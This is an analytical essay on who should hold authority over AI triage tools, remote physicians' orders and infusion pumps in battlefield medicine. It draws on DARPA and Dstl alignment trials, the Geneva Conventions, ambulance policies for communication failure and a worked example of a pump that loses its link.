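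The main American results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions from an AI aligned to those attributes, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI with no alignment target.

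Participants trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to pick between two AIs, they chose the aligned one over the baseline in 85% of decisions. That matches the target for the programme's second phase, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says began in April 2025 and raised the target from 60%.

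A medic forced to choose between two AIs cannot choose to keep the decision. The medic may prefer the aligned program to the baseline and still not want either to run triage. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it planned to include a human triage professional as a control and to ask other professionals which decision-maker they would delegate to, without telling them which was human. That comparison would be better evidence about authority than the 85% figure.

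McVay and colleagues also report that the written assessment predicted how people behaved in a more open-ended virtual-reality scene, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the profiles reflect something real about a medic, at least in simulation.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial using DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment among the participants. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, participants first worked through scenarios on a desktop computer, which gave the researchers a baseline for four priorities: whether a casualty deserved blame, quality of life afterwards, quantity of life, and affiliation with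 the medic's own side. They then entered simulated mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality.

An AI then played a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or opposed the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust him enough to delegate to him. The researchers told participants only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Hiding the AI was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because nobody could reject the lead medic simply for being a machine. But participants therefore believed they were judging a human colleague. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which they delegated more readily to an AI. The British design cannot show whether medics would have been more or less willing to delegate had they known about the AI.

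Dstl gave no results in its notice, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was continuing. No findings had appeared by early October 2026.

People can also trust an AI because it agrees with them, even when they are poorly placed to judge its decisions. Smith and colleagues showed AI triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's choices matched the participant's own. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI. A medic with poor priorities might likewise trust a program because it copies those priorities.

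*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets a more demanding test, arguing that rational delegation should weigh shared values against the accuracy of the agent's beliefs and the actions available to it. A program that shares the medic's values perfectly can still send help to the wrong casualty if a sensor has slipped.

### Choosing whose profile to load

Suppose a medic tends to stay with his current patient and scores 70 on continuing care. The unit's medical director thinks medics stay too long and wants a score of 30. In an invented mass-casualty incident, the program rates "stay with this casualty" at 90 and "move to the next" at 10.

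| Profile loaded | Target | Distance from "stay" | Distance from "move" | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 70 | 20 | 60 | Stay |
| Medical director | 30 | 60 | 20 | Move |
| Average of the two | 50 | 40 | 40 | None |

If the incident produces 20 such choices, whoever loaded the profile has decided all of them in advance. A physician who disagreed would have to countermand them one by one. Calls on the Massachusetts ambulance line average three minutes, so 20 calls would take an hour, and the medic would already have acted on most of the choices.

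Averaging produces a tie here, though it looks like a fair compromise. DARPA envisages aligning algorithms to groups as well as individuals in its *In the Moment* program. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a research paper on Kitware's method, leaves ties out when it calculates accuracy. An algorithm in the field has to choose, so an engineer's tie-breaking rule would determine whether the medic stays.

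If the software is loaded with the medic's own profile, he will find its recommendations familiar and will seldom need to countermand them. But software that copies him offers a poor second opinion. If he hesitates and it agrees with his first instinct, he has learned very little, though he may feel much more confident. Other people may also need to overrule the software more often.

Protocol focus raises the problem most directly. A program set to low protocol focus will depart from the supervising physician's standing orders whenever there is a reason to, and it is strange to permit that on the basis of a medic's personality test. The commander has a similar interest in how far a medic protects himself from danger and how readily he leaves current patients to search for more, two attributes that McVay and colleagues measured. The triage program could recommend a search because the medic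 is brave, even though an officer has ordered him to stay behind cover.

Dstl seems to have a different arrangement in mind, as it hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners and help them treat larger groups more quickly. Most of those practitioners would be using a program aligned to somebody else. If the American findings hold, they will trust it less than one aligned to themselves, and they may countermand it more often. Overriding it could be a useful check or could cancel the benefit of the experienced medic's judgement.

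The controls need protection, whoever makes the choice. In Ravichandran and colleagues' software, a user can swap the alignment target by changing a single setting on the screen, at the command line or in a file. This is convenient for research, but in a unit, a medic could change the triage order for every later casualty without the physician or commander knowing. The software should therefore record each change and show whose profile is active.

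Some rules, including the legal limits on triage priorities, should apply to every profile. Chen and colleagues' program shows one way to enforce them. It rules out actions that break a stated constraint, then selects the best of the rest. If neutral treatment were such a constraint, a preference for the medic's own unit could not have decided between the soldier and the enemy fighter. However, people who checked the program's work said this filtering was one of the steps that most needed improvement.

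A reasonable division of authority would let the medical director fix protocol focus and set a permitted range for the other clinical attributes. The medic's profile would apply within that range, and the commander could set the limits on exposure to danger. Like the tiers in remote intensive care, this division would at least reveal the disagreement before there are casualties to treat.

### Alerts for soldiers without a medic

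In May 2026 the US Army tested triage devices that soldiers with no medical role might use. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes a prize challenge that drew 198 commercial submissions. Each proposed giving medical and non-medical soldiers real-time triage information and predictive alerts about life-threatening conditions. The organisers chose six vendors, which shared $999,000 in prizes and took their equipment to the Bemowo Piskie training area in Poland.

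The vendors trained soldiers to install, operate and troubleshoot the devices. Combat medics then attached sensors to simulated casualties at the point of injury, and evaluators tested whether the devices could identify internal bleeding, unstable circulation and other conditions that are hard to detect early. The casualties moved through successive treatment points so the evaluators could see how well the devices' alerts supported triage as conditions changed. The Army will use the data to decide which products might enter regular procurement.

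The U.S. Army article *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* adds that the AI ran in an app on a device medical personnel already had. Major Garrett Kuipers, who planned the event, wanted to know whether the systems gave useful information, interfered with care and would earn soldiers' trust. Both accounts come from Army offices promoting the event, and neither gives figures for missed injuries or false alarms.

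Neither account addresses who may overrule an alert, with or without a medic present. Both describe medics using the sensors, not a rifleman who receives an alert while alone with a casualty. Under the US teleconsultation guideline, that rifleman would be the responsible caregiver, but the guideline does not cover software alerts.

Unlike the choices in DARPA's programme, an alert for internal bleeding can turn out to be true or false. Someone who can examine the casualty and knows what to look for therefore has the best claim to overrule it. A rifleman can check that the sensor is attached and that the casualty is awake, but he usually cannot rule out bleeding inside the abdomen. An offline first-aid assistant could not examine the casualty for him.

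Letting him silence the alarm without deleting the alert would be safer. He could keep working while the medic or evacuation team still saw the alert, with a note that nobody with medical training had checked it. A commander could still send the vehicle elsewhere, but would know that the medical question was unresolved.

The rifleman also needs a way to disagree when the device gives no alert. If a casualty with normal readings is becoming confused and pale, he should be able to raise the priority. Raising it unnecessarily takes some of the medic's time, but a missed bleed may go untreated until the sensor registers the collapse.

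## What a commander may and may not decide

The commander of the truck has not touched the pump, but he has ordered the casualty unloaded within ten minutes, which may affect the man's chances more than any pump setting. Commanders have wide power to give such orders but much less say over how a particular patient is treated or which of several patients comes first.

### Orders that change care without being clinical

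Five kinds of order belong plainly to the commander, and each can alter what the pump does for the casualty:

| Order | The commander's reason | Effect on the casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The position is no longer safe | Treatment stops while soldiers carry him, and the pump may lose power |
| Security | The medic would come under fire | Nobody can reach the pump |
| Evacuation | Other wounded need the vehicle | He waits longer for a surgeon |
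| Radio silence | A transmission could reveal the unit | The remote physician can neither advise nor adjust the pump |
| Supplies | More casualties are likely | The pump has less fluid to give |

A rough way to recognise such an order is to ask whether the commander would give it without knowing which patient it affected. "No transmissions until dark" passes this test, but "turn that man's pump down" does not. The test works less well when there is only one casualty, because "use no more fluid today" is then very close to a decision about his treatment. A commander can mostly avoid the problem by setting how much fluid is available and letting the medic decide who gets it.

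*Revised French military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* requires rules, agreed in advance, for when casualties outnumber units of blood. Priority goes to patients who have survivable bleeding, are expected to benefit from a transfusion, and can have their bleeding controlled within a realistic time. The commander may be the only one who knows when a vehicle can get through, so the medic needs that estimate from him, but whether the patient can last that long is a medical judgement.

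The choice of hospital is harder to classify as a medical or a command decision. *Clinical Partnering* discusses a case in which a coalition's policy normally sends wounded local forces to their own country's military hospital. A helicopter crew takes a wounded policeman to the coalition's hospital instead, because the care there is better. The policy rations beds, which is a matter for command, but the crew is responsible for one patient and can see that he will do worse if they follow the policy.

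Allies also disagree about who should make the final decision on such policies. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's medical doctrine about giving a NATO commander final authority over who is eligible for care. It warned that this could conflict with American policy and the law of armed conflict, which already specify whom its forces must treat.

### What the treaties require

Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) on Wounded and Sick in Armed Forces* (1949) contains the main rule on priority: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids a party to wilfully leave the wounded without medical care or to discriminate on grounds such as nationality.

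The convention gives commanders more discretion over movement than over priority of treatment, because its sentence on priority is not qualified by military considerations or by what is possible. An army forced to abandon its wounded to the enemy must leave medical staff and supplies with them only "as far as military considerations permit". Article 15 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to collect the wounded, and a commander under fire has some latitude to judge what is possible.

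Article 10 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty, requires that the wounded receive care "to the fullest extent practicable" and allows no distinction among them except on medical grounds. Under Article 16, nobody may punish the people giving care for medical work that is compatible with medical ethics, or compel them to act against those ethics. According to *Medical duties* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, nobody may require medical staff to give priority to any person or group.

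The 1949 convention binds every state. More than 170 have joined Protocol I, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, regards the ban on compelling medical staff to act unethically as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The US government has disputed the methods of the ICRC's study of customary law, so an American medic who relied on that ban alone would have less certain legal protection than a German one.

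Neither treaty makes every clinical choice immune from orders. A competent doctor could defend a high pressure target for the casualty's brain or a low one for his wound, so an order to use either would not obviously compel the medic to act unethically. The main objection to a commander choosing the target is that he lacks the training and the delegated authority. An order to stop treating the man because he will never fight again would be different, since it would withhold care for a non-medical reason.

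### American policy on commanders and patients

The Department of Defense's *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (Instruction 6025.27, 2017) applies to health care personnel throughout the US armed forces. Its latest known amendment, in May 2025, was administrative. Under the instruction, the patient is "a primary responsibility", but "extraordinary circumstances" of mission or military necessity may call for further considerations and advice from an ethicist. Staff must advocate for their patients' health while respecting lawful military authority. They may not discriminate by rank, so a commander cannot move a wounded officer ahead of a private merely because of his rank.

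The instruction has practical provisions for disagreement. The services must:

- teach commanders the legal and ethical limits on what medical staff may do in support of operations;
- support medical staff in advising their commanders directly on ethics;
- tell staff how to state dissent or ask to be excused from a procedure they find objectionable;
- train medical staff together with the commanders they will deploy with, where practicable.

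These provisions help more before a mission than during one. Staff send ethical questions through an online portal, which is of little use to a medic who has ten minutes to decide. A medic who asks to be excused may be the only medic present. The instruction protects sincere expressions of conscience only where they would not harm readiness, unit cohesion or discipline, and it leaves open who prevails if the commander insists.

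The Department's *Law of War Manual* covers medical priority in its discussion of care for enemy wounded. That placement matters because the most contested order a commander might give mainly concerns his own soldiers.

### Treating first those who can fight again

Suppose one soldier has a deep cut in his hand and another is bleeding into his chest. A commander about to lose the position wants the first man stitched and back at his weapon before the medic treats the second.

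Under the US Army's usual triage categories, the chest wound comes first. *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations* (Butler, 2026) lists the categories from the Army's field manual. "Immediate" patients need care at once to save life, limb or eyesight. "Delayed" patients can safely wait after emergency treatment, and "minimal" patients need little treatment and can soon return to duty. "Expectant" patients are so badly hurt that only complicated, prolonged treatment would improve their chances. Some military writers now propose treating the minimal group first in a large war, an approach known by names such as situational or reverse triage.

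In *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, a 2003 textbook chapter, Beam writes that the Army's 1985 manual for planning medical support gave high priority to returning soldiers to duty. A later edition ranked it last, behind saving lives and providing state-of-the-art care. The ranking was meant for planners whose priorities conflicted, so it did not directly determine whom a medic should treat.

Beam also gives reasons for returning lightly wounded soldiers to duty. If one man leaves, somebody else must take his place and those who remain face more danger. If a minor wound gets a soldier sent home, many others may report one. These are good reasons to return a soldier to duty once he has been treated, but they do not show that he should be treated before a man who is dying.

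The argument for treating lightly wounded soldiers first is that they can return to the fight and help win it. Butler describes the reasoning that winning quickly is the best way to heal the most people, and considers the practice justifiable in war. The strongest example is a soldier with a cut hand who operates the only weapon protecting the aid post. Without him, everyone inside may die. Gross argues in *Caring for Compatriots* that military necessity can sometimes outweigh medical need, and accepts that this may occasionally mean breaking international law or a principle of medical ethics.

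Article 12 covers wounded "members of the armed forces", with no exception for a state's own. This counts against another argument, that the article was never meant to govern an army's treatment of its own troops, although the placement of the American manual's discussion lends that argument some support. ICRC's *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces* also points out that the law defines the wounded without reference to nationality or allegiance.

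The wording of Article 12 is the best argument that giving casualties priority by their usefulness in battle is unlawful. Its drafters allowed for military considerations when an army abandons its wounded, but not in the rule on priority of treatment two paragraphs earlier. The ICRC accepts triage by severity of wounds as a permitted distinction, but usefulness in battle is not a measure of severity. Butler is sympathetic to the practice but concedes that it appears to conflict with humanitarian law. He also warns that asking medical staff to help a walking patient at the expense of a dying one could cause irreparable harm, and he worries about moral injury to the staff who must do it.

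*Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, a 2024 article by Gross, states that rules for mass casualties oblige caregivers to return their own soldiers to battle before treating more critically wounded patients. This obligation goes further than the Army categories that Butler lists, and Butler presents return-to-duty priority as a change under discussion.

Often there is no conflict, for instance when a second soldier can bandage the hand while the medic treats the chest. A medic might also have a medical reason to treat a light wound first, such as freeing the man to carry stretchers. An order that makes the dying man wait only so that the other can fight is very hard to reconcile with Article 12. Butler asks for clear medical rules of engagement but does not identify the officer who could order this kind of triage. An army that wanted the option would need to decide on it at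 a senior level, with legal advice, long before a commander faced the choice.

### When the order is a number in the software

A commander could produce the same result without giving a spoken order. Imagine a triage program that scores each casualty from 0 to 100 for medical urgency and for how soon he could fight again. It combines the two as follows:

priority = (1 − *w*) × urgency + *w* × fitness to return

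The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. In this invented example, the man with the chest wound scores 90 for urgency and 10 for fitness, and the man with the cut hand scores 40 and 90.

| Weight on return to duty | Chest wound | Cut hand | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40 | Chest wound |
| 0.3 | 66 | 55 | Chest wound |
| 0.4 | 58 | 60 | Cut hand |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.38. If medics must follow the ranking, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 is effectively an order to treat the cut hand first. If the ranking is only advice, the change is closer to pressure than to an order, although a busy medic may follow the ranking anyway.

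A commander's change to the algorithm is also harder for a medic to resist than a spoken order. The medic can object to an unlawful order, but may assume that a new ranking reflects a change in a casualty's condition. The protection against compulsion does little for a medic who does not know that a commander has intervened.

Commanders should still be able to enter facts. If no helicopter can come for six hours, a casualty who needs surgery within one hour may no longer benefit from the last unit of blood, and the program should adjust its ranking accordingly. The reason for that change is medical, even though the commander supplied the information. A commander could abuse this by entering a false delay, so the program should record who entered the estimate and when. The medical director, not the commander, should control *w*, and Article 12 provides a good case for fixing it at zero.

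### A casualty alone in an unmanned vehicle

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional evacuation in which a commander and a machine share decisions about a wounded man. It proposes replacing "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises a machine closely enough to intervene, with command. Under this approach, the commander states the purpose and the limits, and the machine works out how to proceed.

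In the story, an explosion leaves a soldier unconscious, and he needs surgery immediately. Air defences rule out a helicopter. The medic loads him into an unmanned ground vehicle, and his vital signs stream to the medic's tablet and the vehicle's console. The vehicle offers the commander a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and consult him if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

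Dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which it is allowed to do without approval because this adds only 2–3%. A fallen tree then requires a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards. The soldier reaches the hospital.

| Decision | Who makes it in the story |
|---|---|
| Whether to use the vehicle | The commander |
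| Route, and concealment before speed | The commander |
| Speed and small detours | The vehicle, within the commander's limits |
| Watching the vital signs | The medic and the vehicle, then the surgical team |
| Stopping or recalling the vehicle | Nobody is named |
| Changing treatment on the way | Nobody is named |

The commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission, so he could presumably order the vehicle to stop while he has a link to it. The medic can watch the soldier's blood pressure fall but has no stated power to do anything about it. Stopping might not help, because nobody is on board to treat the soldier. The medic would more likely want the vehicle to go faster, but that would give up some concealment and could expose the rest of the unit, so the commander would have to decide.

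The commander's order sets reporting limits for detection and delay, but none for the patient's condition. On a 60-minute journey, it requires the vehicle to consult him about a detour of more than three minutes, but not to tell him that the soldier's blood pressure has collapsed. A medic who is not busy with someone else may see this on the tablet and shout across to him.

A percentage is also a poor measure of the medical risk of a delay, because three extra minutes may be harmless to a stable patient and fatal to one with a blocked airway. Before the vehicle left, the medic or a remote physician could estimate the longest journey the patient was likely to survive and choose the readings that should trigger an alert. The commander would still pick the route, but he would know the risk each one might pose to the patient.

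If the soldier travelled with the pump from the truck, somebody would also need authority over the pump's target. The vehicle's program already monitors the casualty and makes decisions to achieve the commander's purpose. If engineers connected it to the pump, the commander's preference for concealment might affect treatment, for example if the program slowed the infusion to save battery power. Keeping the two programs separate, with a clinician responsible for the pump, would prevent a tactical instruction from accidentally changing the casualty's treatment.

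Hepworth and colleagues argue that command keeps people accountable, because an identifiable commander delegates the task and sets its limits. This argument is convincing for the vehicle's route, which a commander is trained to judge, but weaker for the patient's care, because the commander never had any clinical authority to delegate to the vehicle.

### Airline captains and ship's masters

Civil aviation and shipping have long put a non-medical commander in charge of a journey while a doctor advises remotely. Under US federal aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. Many airlines contract with a medical centre on the ground whose physicians advise the crew about a sick passenger. The physician may recommend landing early, but only the captain can weigh that advice against the weather, fuel and runway.

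*Outcomes of Medical Emergencies on Commercial Airline Flights* (Peterson and colleagues, 2013) examined 11,920 emergencies that five airlines referred to one such centre between 2008 and 2010. The aircraft diverted in 7.3% of them. *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (2025) covers 77,790 events that 84 airlines reported in 2022 and 2023, of which 1.7% involved a diversion.

Much of that fall probably comes from differences in what the airlines reported. The older study counted one emergency per 604 flights and the newer study one event per 212, so the newer figures probably include milder cases. Medical diversions fell from about one in 8,300 flights to about one in 12,000, a much smaller change. Neither rate measures how often captains followed advice to divert, because most passengers were never ill enough for a physician to recommend it.

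The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) forbids the shipowner or anyone else to prevent the master from taking a decision that he judges necessary for safety of life. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 requires states to provide ships with free medical advice by radio or satellite at any hour. A ship carrying 100 or more people on an international voyage of more than three days must have a doctor. Smaller crews may rely on an officer with some medical training. On some ships the master both commands and gives the care, with the remote doctor as the only clinician involved.

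The truck commander's position is closer to the captain's. Both control a vehicle that other people need, and both can decide where it goes without choosing a drug dose. On that model, the physician on the satellite phone would tell the commander how soon the casualty needs a surgeon, and the commander would decide whether the truck could take the casualty there.

The comparison with an airline captain is less reassuring about how the commander would decide. A captain who diverts costs the airline money and delays passengers, but seldom puts them in much danger. The commander may have to risk several healthy soldiers to save one wounded man, so he will sometimes have good reason to refuse a recommendation that a captain would accept. Refusing does not give him authority over the pump. The medic still has to treat the casualty for the longer wait, perhaps with a different pressure target,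 and needs to hear about the delay as soon as the commander decides on it.

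## Who decides when the link drops

If the satellite phone fails, the pump may go on following the physician's last instruction, and the medic can no longer argue with the physician about it or ask whether it still stands. American ambulance services have rules for losing radio contact, and the US military's teleconsultation guideline includes a plan for it. Both cover what a person may do next, but not a machine that is already carrying out a remote order.

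### Four ways to lose the physician

A rule that suits one kind of lost link may be dangerous in another:

| Condition | What happens to messages | Difficulty for authority |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Nothing passes in either direction | Somebody at the scene must hold every power over the device |
| Intermittent link | Messages pass in bursts | Control can change hands several times without both sides noticing |
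| Delayed link | Everything arrives, but late | An order may answer a condition the patient is no longer in |
| Silent link | The equipment works, but transmitting would reveal the unit | The commander has cut off the physician on purpose |

Jamming can cause the first two. Delay often has more ordinary causes, and Robbins and colleagues name satellite relays, filters, firewalls and scanning software. They advise caregivers who can communicate only in short windows to use the urgent phone service even for routine questions, because a reply through the web portal might arrive after the window closes.

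In war, a unit may keep a working link silent because an enemy can find a radio or phone by its transmissions. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) gives this as one reason for building medical software that needs no network. Many radios can receive without transmitting, so a physician might still broadcast advice to a medic who cannot answer. The medic could not read the dose back or mention that the dressing is wet. An infusion pump that keeps searching for its network is also transmitting, so the commander needs a way to turn off its radio without stopping the infusion.

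Extra radios help with some of these conditions. *FT Belvoir Joint Training Event Modernizes Battlefield Care with Integrated Tech Demonstration* (GarciaCordero, Singh and Hochevar, 2026) describes a system that collected vital signs from wearable sensors and could send them over military radios, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and satellites. If a hill blocks one path, another may work, but an order not to transmit closes all the radio paths at once.

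San Luis Obispo County EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2017) also counts it as a failure when a paramedic gets through to the hospital but no nurse or emergency physician is free to take the call. Including these calls makes sense, because many of the failed calls in the Texas data had a similar cause.

### What ambulance crews may do without an answer

The California Code of Regulations provides for local criteria for emergency treatment during a communication failure, and these criteria differ widely between counties. Of four county policies, Yolo County EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018) is the strictest and Monterey County EMS's *Base Hosptial Communciation Failure* (2024) is the most permissive, with San Diego County EMS Office's *Communications Failure* (2025) and San Mateo County EMS Agency's *Base Hospital Communications* (2026) in between.

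| Agency | What the paramedic may give without contact | What the permission leaves out | What the paramedic must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo County EMS Agency | Necessary procedures in the county's protocols | Anything the protocols reserve for a physician's order or contact | A spoken report to the physician as soon as contact returns |
| San Diego County EMS Office | Standing orders and treatments that normally need a base hospital order | Treatments that need a base hospital physician's order | A spoken report as soon as contact returns, and a form within 24 hours |
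| San Mateo County EMS Agency | Care that the protocol normally makes conditional on a base hospital order | Care outside the protocol | The patient record after delivery, and a written explanation within 24 hours |
| Monterey County EMS | Any advanced procedure in the county's protocols for which the paramedic has training | Anything outside that training or those protocols | Spoken reports when contact returns and on arrival, and a form within 24 hours |

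Outside Yolo County, the paramedic must also judge that waiting could harm the patient. Imperial County EMS Agency's *Base Hospital Contact* (2025) is similar to Monterey's policy and allows treatment beyond standing orders if the patient's condition warrants it.

San Diego County EMS Office's *Patient Management Standards* (2025) separates treatments into standing orders, base hospital orders and base hospital physician orders. Because the county already sorts treatments this way, it can take a middle position when the radio fails. Paramedics may then give treatments that normally need a base hospital order, but not those that need a base hospital physician order.

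A Yolo patient may go without a drug that the paramedic carries and knows how to give because the ambulance has lost contact in a valley, while a Monterey patient may receive a drug that the physician would have refused. Neither county's policy includes data on patient outcomes, so we can't tell from them which mistake kills more patients. The answer presumably depends on the drug, which favours San Diego's approach of deciding treatment by treatment, although that means more work for the medical director.

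San Diego counts an ordinary busy period as a failure only if the crew has made reasonable attempts to reach more than one base hospital, because a crew that dislikes calling might be quick to decide that the radio has failed. The crew can also use a mobile phone or ask the dispatch centre to pass on how ill the patient is and where the ambulance is going. A commenter in San Diego County EMS Office's *P-405.2 Public Comments Received* asked the county to count high radio traffic as a failure. The commenter also raised the possibility of letting another physician direct the crew when no base hospital can, which would have required changing a second policy. A military unit could likewise consider whether to let a doctor in a neighbouring battalion direct its medics.

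The reports have a practical use besides discipline. San Diego County EMS Office's *Communications Failure Form (P-405A)* records the crew's approximate location so that the county can track areas with a weak signal. San Mateo's "Disrupted Communications authority delegation" gives the paramedic authority to act, but the paramedic must be ready to show that the decisions and treatment were appropriate, and may have to answer for acting badly.

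*Communications failure protocols*, in the New Jersey Administrative Code, requires each advanced ambulance service to write protocols for lost contact and its medical director to review and sign them every year. The state health department must approve the protocols before crews use them. A unit could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged for its medics.

A military version would have to cover a longer period. San Diego's and San Mateo's permissions end when the crew regains contact or delivers the patient, and San Mateo requires the paramedic to leave for hospital as soon as possible. A soldier's link may be down for twelve hours with no hospital to drive to. A protocol that allows one dose of a sedative on the way to an emergency department does not specify how many doses a medic should give overnight. San Diego's definition of a lost link also covers weak signals, broken equipment,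 busy systems and unintelligible voices, but not a crew ordered not to use a working radio.

### When permission goes with the physician

In 2012, a German crew that lost its link was no longer permitted to give an opioid. But Bergrath and colleagues report that an emergency physician attended about half of all German emergency missions, so many crews could expect a doctor in person, whereas a medic in a truck usually cannot.

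German law has since given paramedics more independence, but that independence ends once remote care begins. If the call breaks off, someone has to decide whether the paramedic regains it. A paramedic who tried to call should not be allowed to do less than one who never called.

The problem is harder in the Dutch studies of leg surgery, because the remote surgeon's supervision may be what makes the operation lawful. If the link drops before the first cut, the medic can decline to operate, and the casualty is no worse off than before the call. Once the medic has cut, stopping leaves an open wound and perhaps a compartment still under pressure. The medic would then need permission to make the leg safe, which might mean finishing the operation or only controlling the bleeding and covering the wound. Rules for a lost link should therefore treat starting a procedure and finishing one separately,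 but the Californian policies mostly concern starting.

### Planning down to the last row

A PACE plan lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means, in the order in which a unit should try them. Robbins and colleagues recommend one plan for the casualty's care and another for the equipment that connects the caregiver to a specialist. Their detailed example looks like this:

| Level | Care | Equipment |
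|---|---|---|
| Primary | Treat and evacuate as usual, and consult a specialist if a delay exceeds the caregiver's skills or supplies | Mains power, cable internet and dedicated telemedicine equipment |
| Alternate | If one official service does not answer, use the other | Solar-charged battery, mobile network, and a phone or tablet |
| Contingency | Call or e-mail a doctor the unit has identified beforehand, and consider looking for help online | Petrol generator, satellite link, laptop, camera and e-mail |
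| Emergency | With no consultation possible, use unapproved, non-standard local solutions | Batteries, and a telephone or radio |

The equipment plan and the care plan do not move down their levels together. The emergency level of the equipment plan still provides a call, and Robbins and colleagues let units mix power, network and equipment from different levels. The satellite phone in the truck uses a contingency-level network and an emergency-level battery, yet the medic still receives the specialist advice planned for the upper levels of care. The care plan reaches its emergency level when every piece of equipment has failed or the commander has forbidden its use.

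At the contingency level, the medic phones a friend. The friend may be an excellent neurosurgeon but, like an ADVISOR consultant, cannot authorize the medic to do anything new. Both should therefore be clear about which treatments the medic may already give.

For the emergency level, Robbins and colleagues suggest local solutions such as using whatever medical help the surrounding community offers and "high-risk care by untrained individual". The aim is the best possible outcome in the circumstances. They tell units to prepare by finding out which hospitals and other medical resources are nearby, contacting them early, and packing manuals and textbooks for when there is no internet.

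Their guideline describes these solutions as unapproved and does not give anyone permission to use them. The local caregiver remains responsible for safety and quality. A medic who follows the plan to its last level could therefore do what the planners expected and still exceed the authority the supervising physician delegated. San Mateo's policy avoids this by delegating the authority in writing. A medical director could do the same by listing the treatments permitted when nobody answers and saying whether a soldier with no medical training may give any of them. Taking a casualty to a foreign civilian hospital would also need the commander's agreement because it affects security.

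Some of the preparation is cheap. Robbins and colleagues recommend having a second phone or radio at both ends and exchanging call-back numbers at the start of the conversation. They also want medics and specialists to practise with deliberately poor connections and to switch technologies during a case.

### The pump after the physician has gone

In the invented fluid example, the casualty's systolic pressure stayed at 78 mmHg. The physician raised the target from 100 to 110, and the pump began delivering 64 mL a minute. Now let the link fail after three minutes. The pump has used 192 mL of the half-litre bag, and 308 mL remains. It could then do one of four things:

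| Response to the lost link | Flow (mL per minute) | Time until the bag is empty | Time until only 250 mL is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the physician's target of 110 | 64 | 4.8 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Return to the default of 100 | 44 | 7.0 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Stop | 0 | Never | Never |
| Let the medic set the target, here 90 | 24 | 12.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The last column matters if the medic is keeping 250 mL for the second casualty. That leaves only 58 mL for the first, and the choice of target then makes a difference of about a minute and a half.

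Keeping the physician's target respects a judgement made only three minutes ago, and the casualty's brain needs pressure as much as it did before the phone failed. But the physician set only the pressure, and the pump will keep changing the flow to maintain it. If the casualty's pressure falls to 68, the pump will raise its rate to 84 mL a minute and the bag will last 3.7 minutes. The physician might well have reconsidered on seeing that, because a falling pressure despite so much fluid suggests serious bleeding.

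Everyone can learn the default before the mission, but whoever chose it knew nothing about this casualty. Returning to 100 also discards the physician's only contribution, the suspicion of a head injury.

Stopping the pump could be the most dangerous of the four options for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the infusion. It saves fluid and may look cautious because no machine is left running unsupervised, but a broken phone is no evidence that the patient needs less fluid. The pump should stop for a medical reason, a fault in the pump itself, or a person's command.

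Passing the target to the medic gives the decision to someone who can see the dressing. This fails if the medic is treating another patient and does not notice the change. The medic also needs to know why the target was 110, and may otherwise overlook the physician's concern about the brain.

The pump must first detect that the link is lost, which it can do only by waiting for a message that does not come. If it waits five minutes before raising an alarm, the bag will already be empty, whereas a one-minute wait will use 64 mL and leave 244 mL. Too short a wait would set off an alarm whenever the truck passed behind a building, and the medic would soon learn to ignore it.

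As a reasonable compromise, the pump could sound an alarm early and keep the physician's target for another 50 mL, which takes about 47 seconds. Its screen would show the target, when the physician set it and why. The medic could then confirm the target, change it within the medical director's limits, or stop the pump. If nobody responded, the pump would switch to the director's default. The limit on total volume would apply throughout, so an unattended pump could not use the second casualty's share.

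### When an old order should lapse

The physician's order for 110 should expire at some point, even if the medic agreed with it, because the physician cannot revise it in a later conversation once the link is lost.

A time limit on the physician's order can be useless by itself. In the truck, a ten-minute limit would have no effect because the bag runs out in less than five. A volume limit suits a fluid pump better. The physician might say, "Aim for 110 for the next 150 mL, then go back to 100 unless you hear from me." At 64 mL a minute, that order would lapse after about 2.3 minutes.

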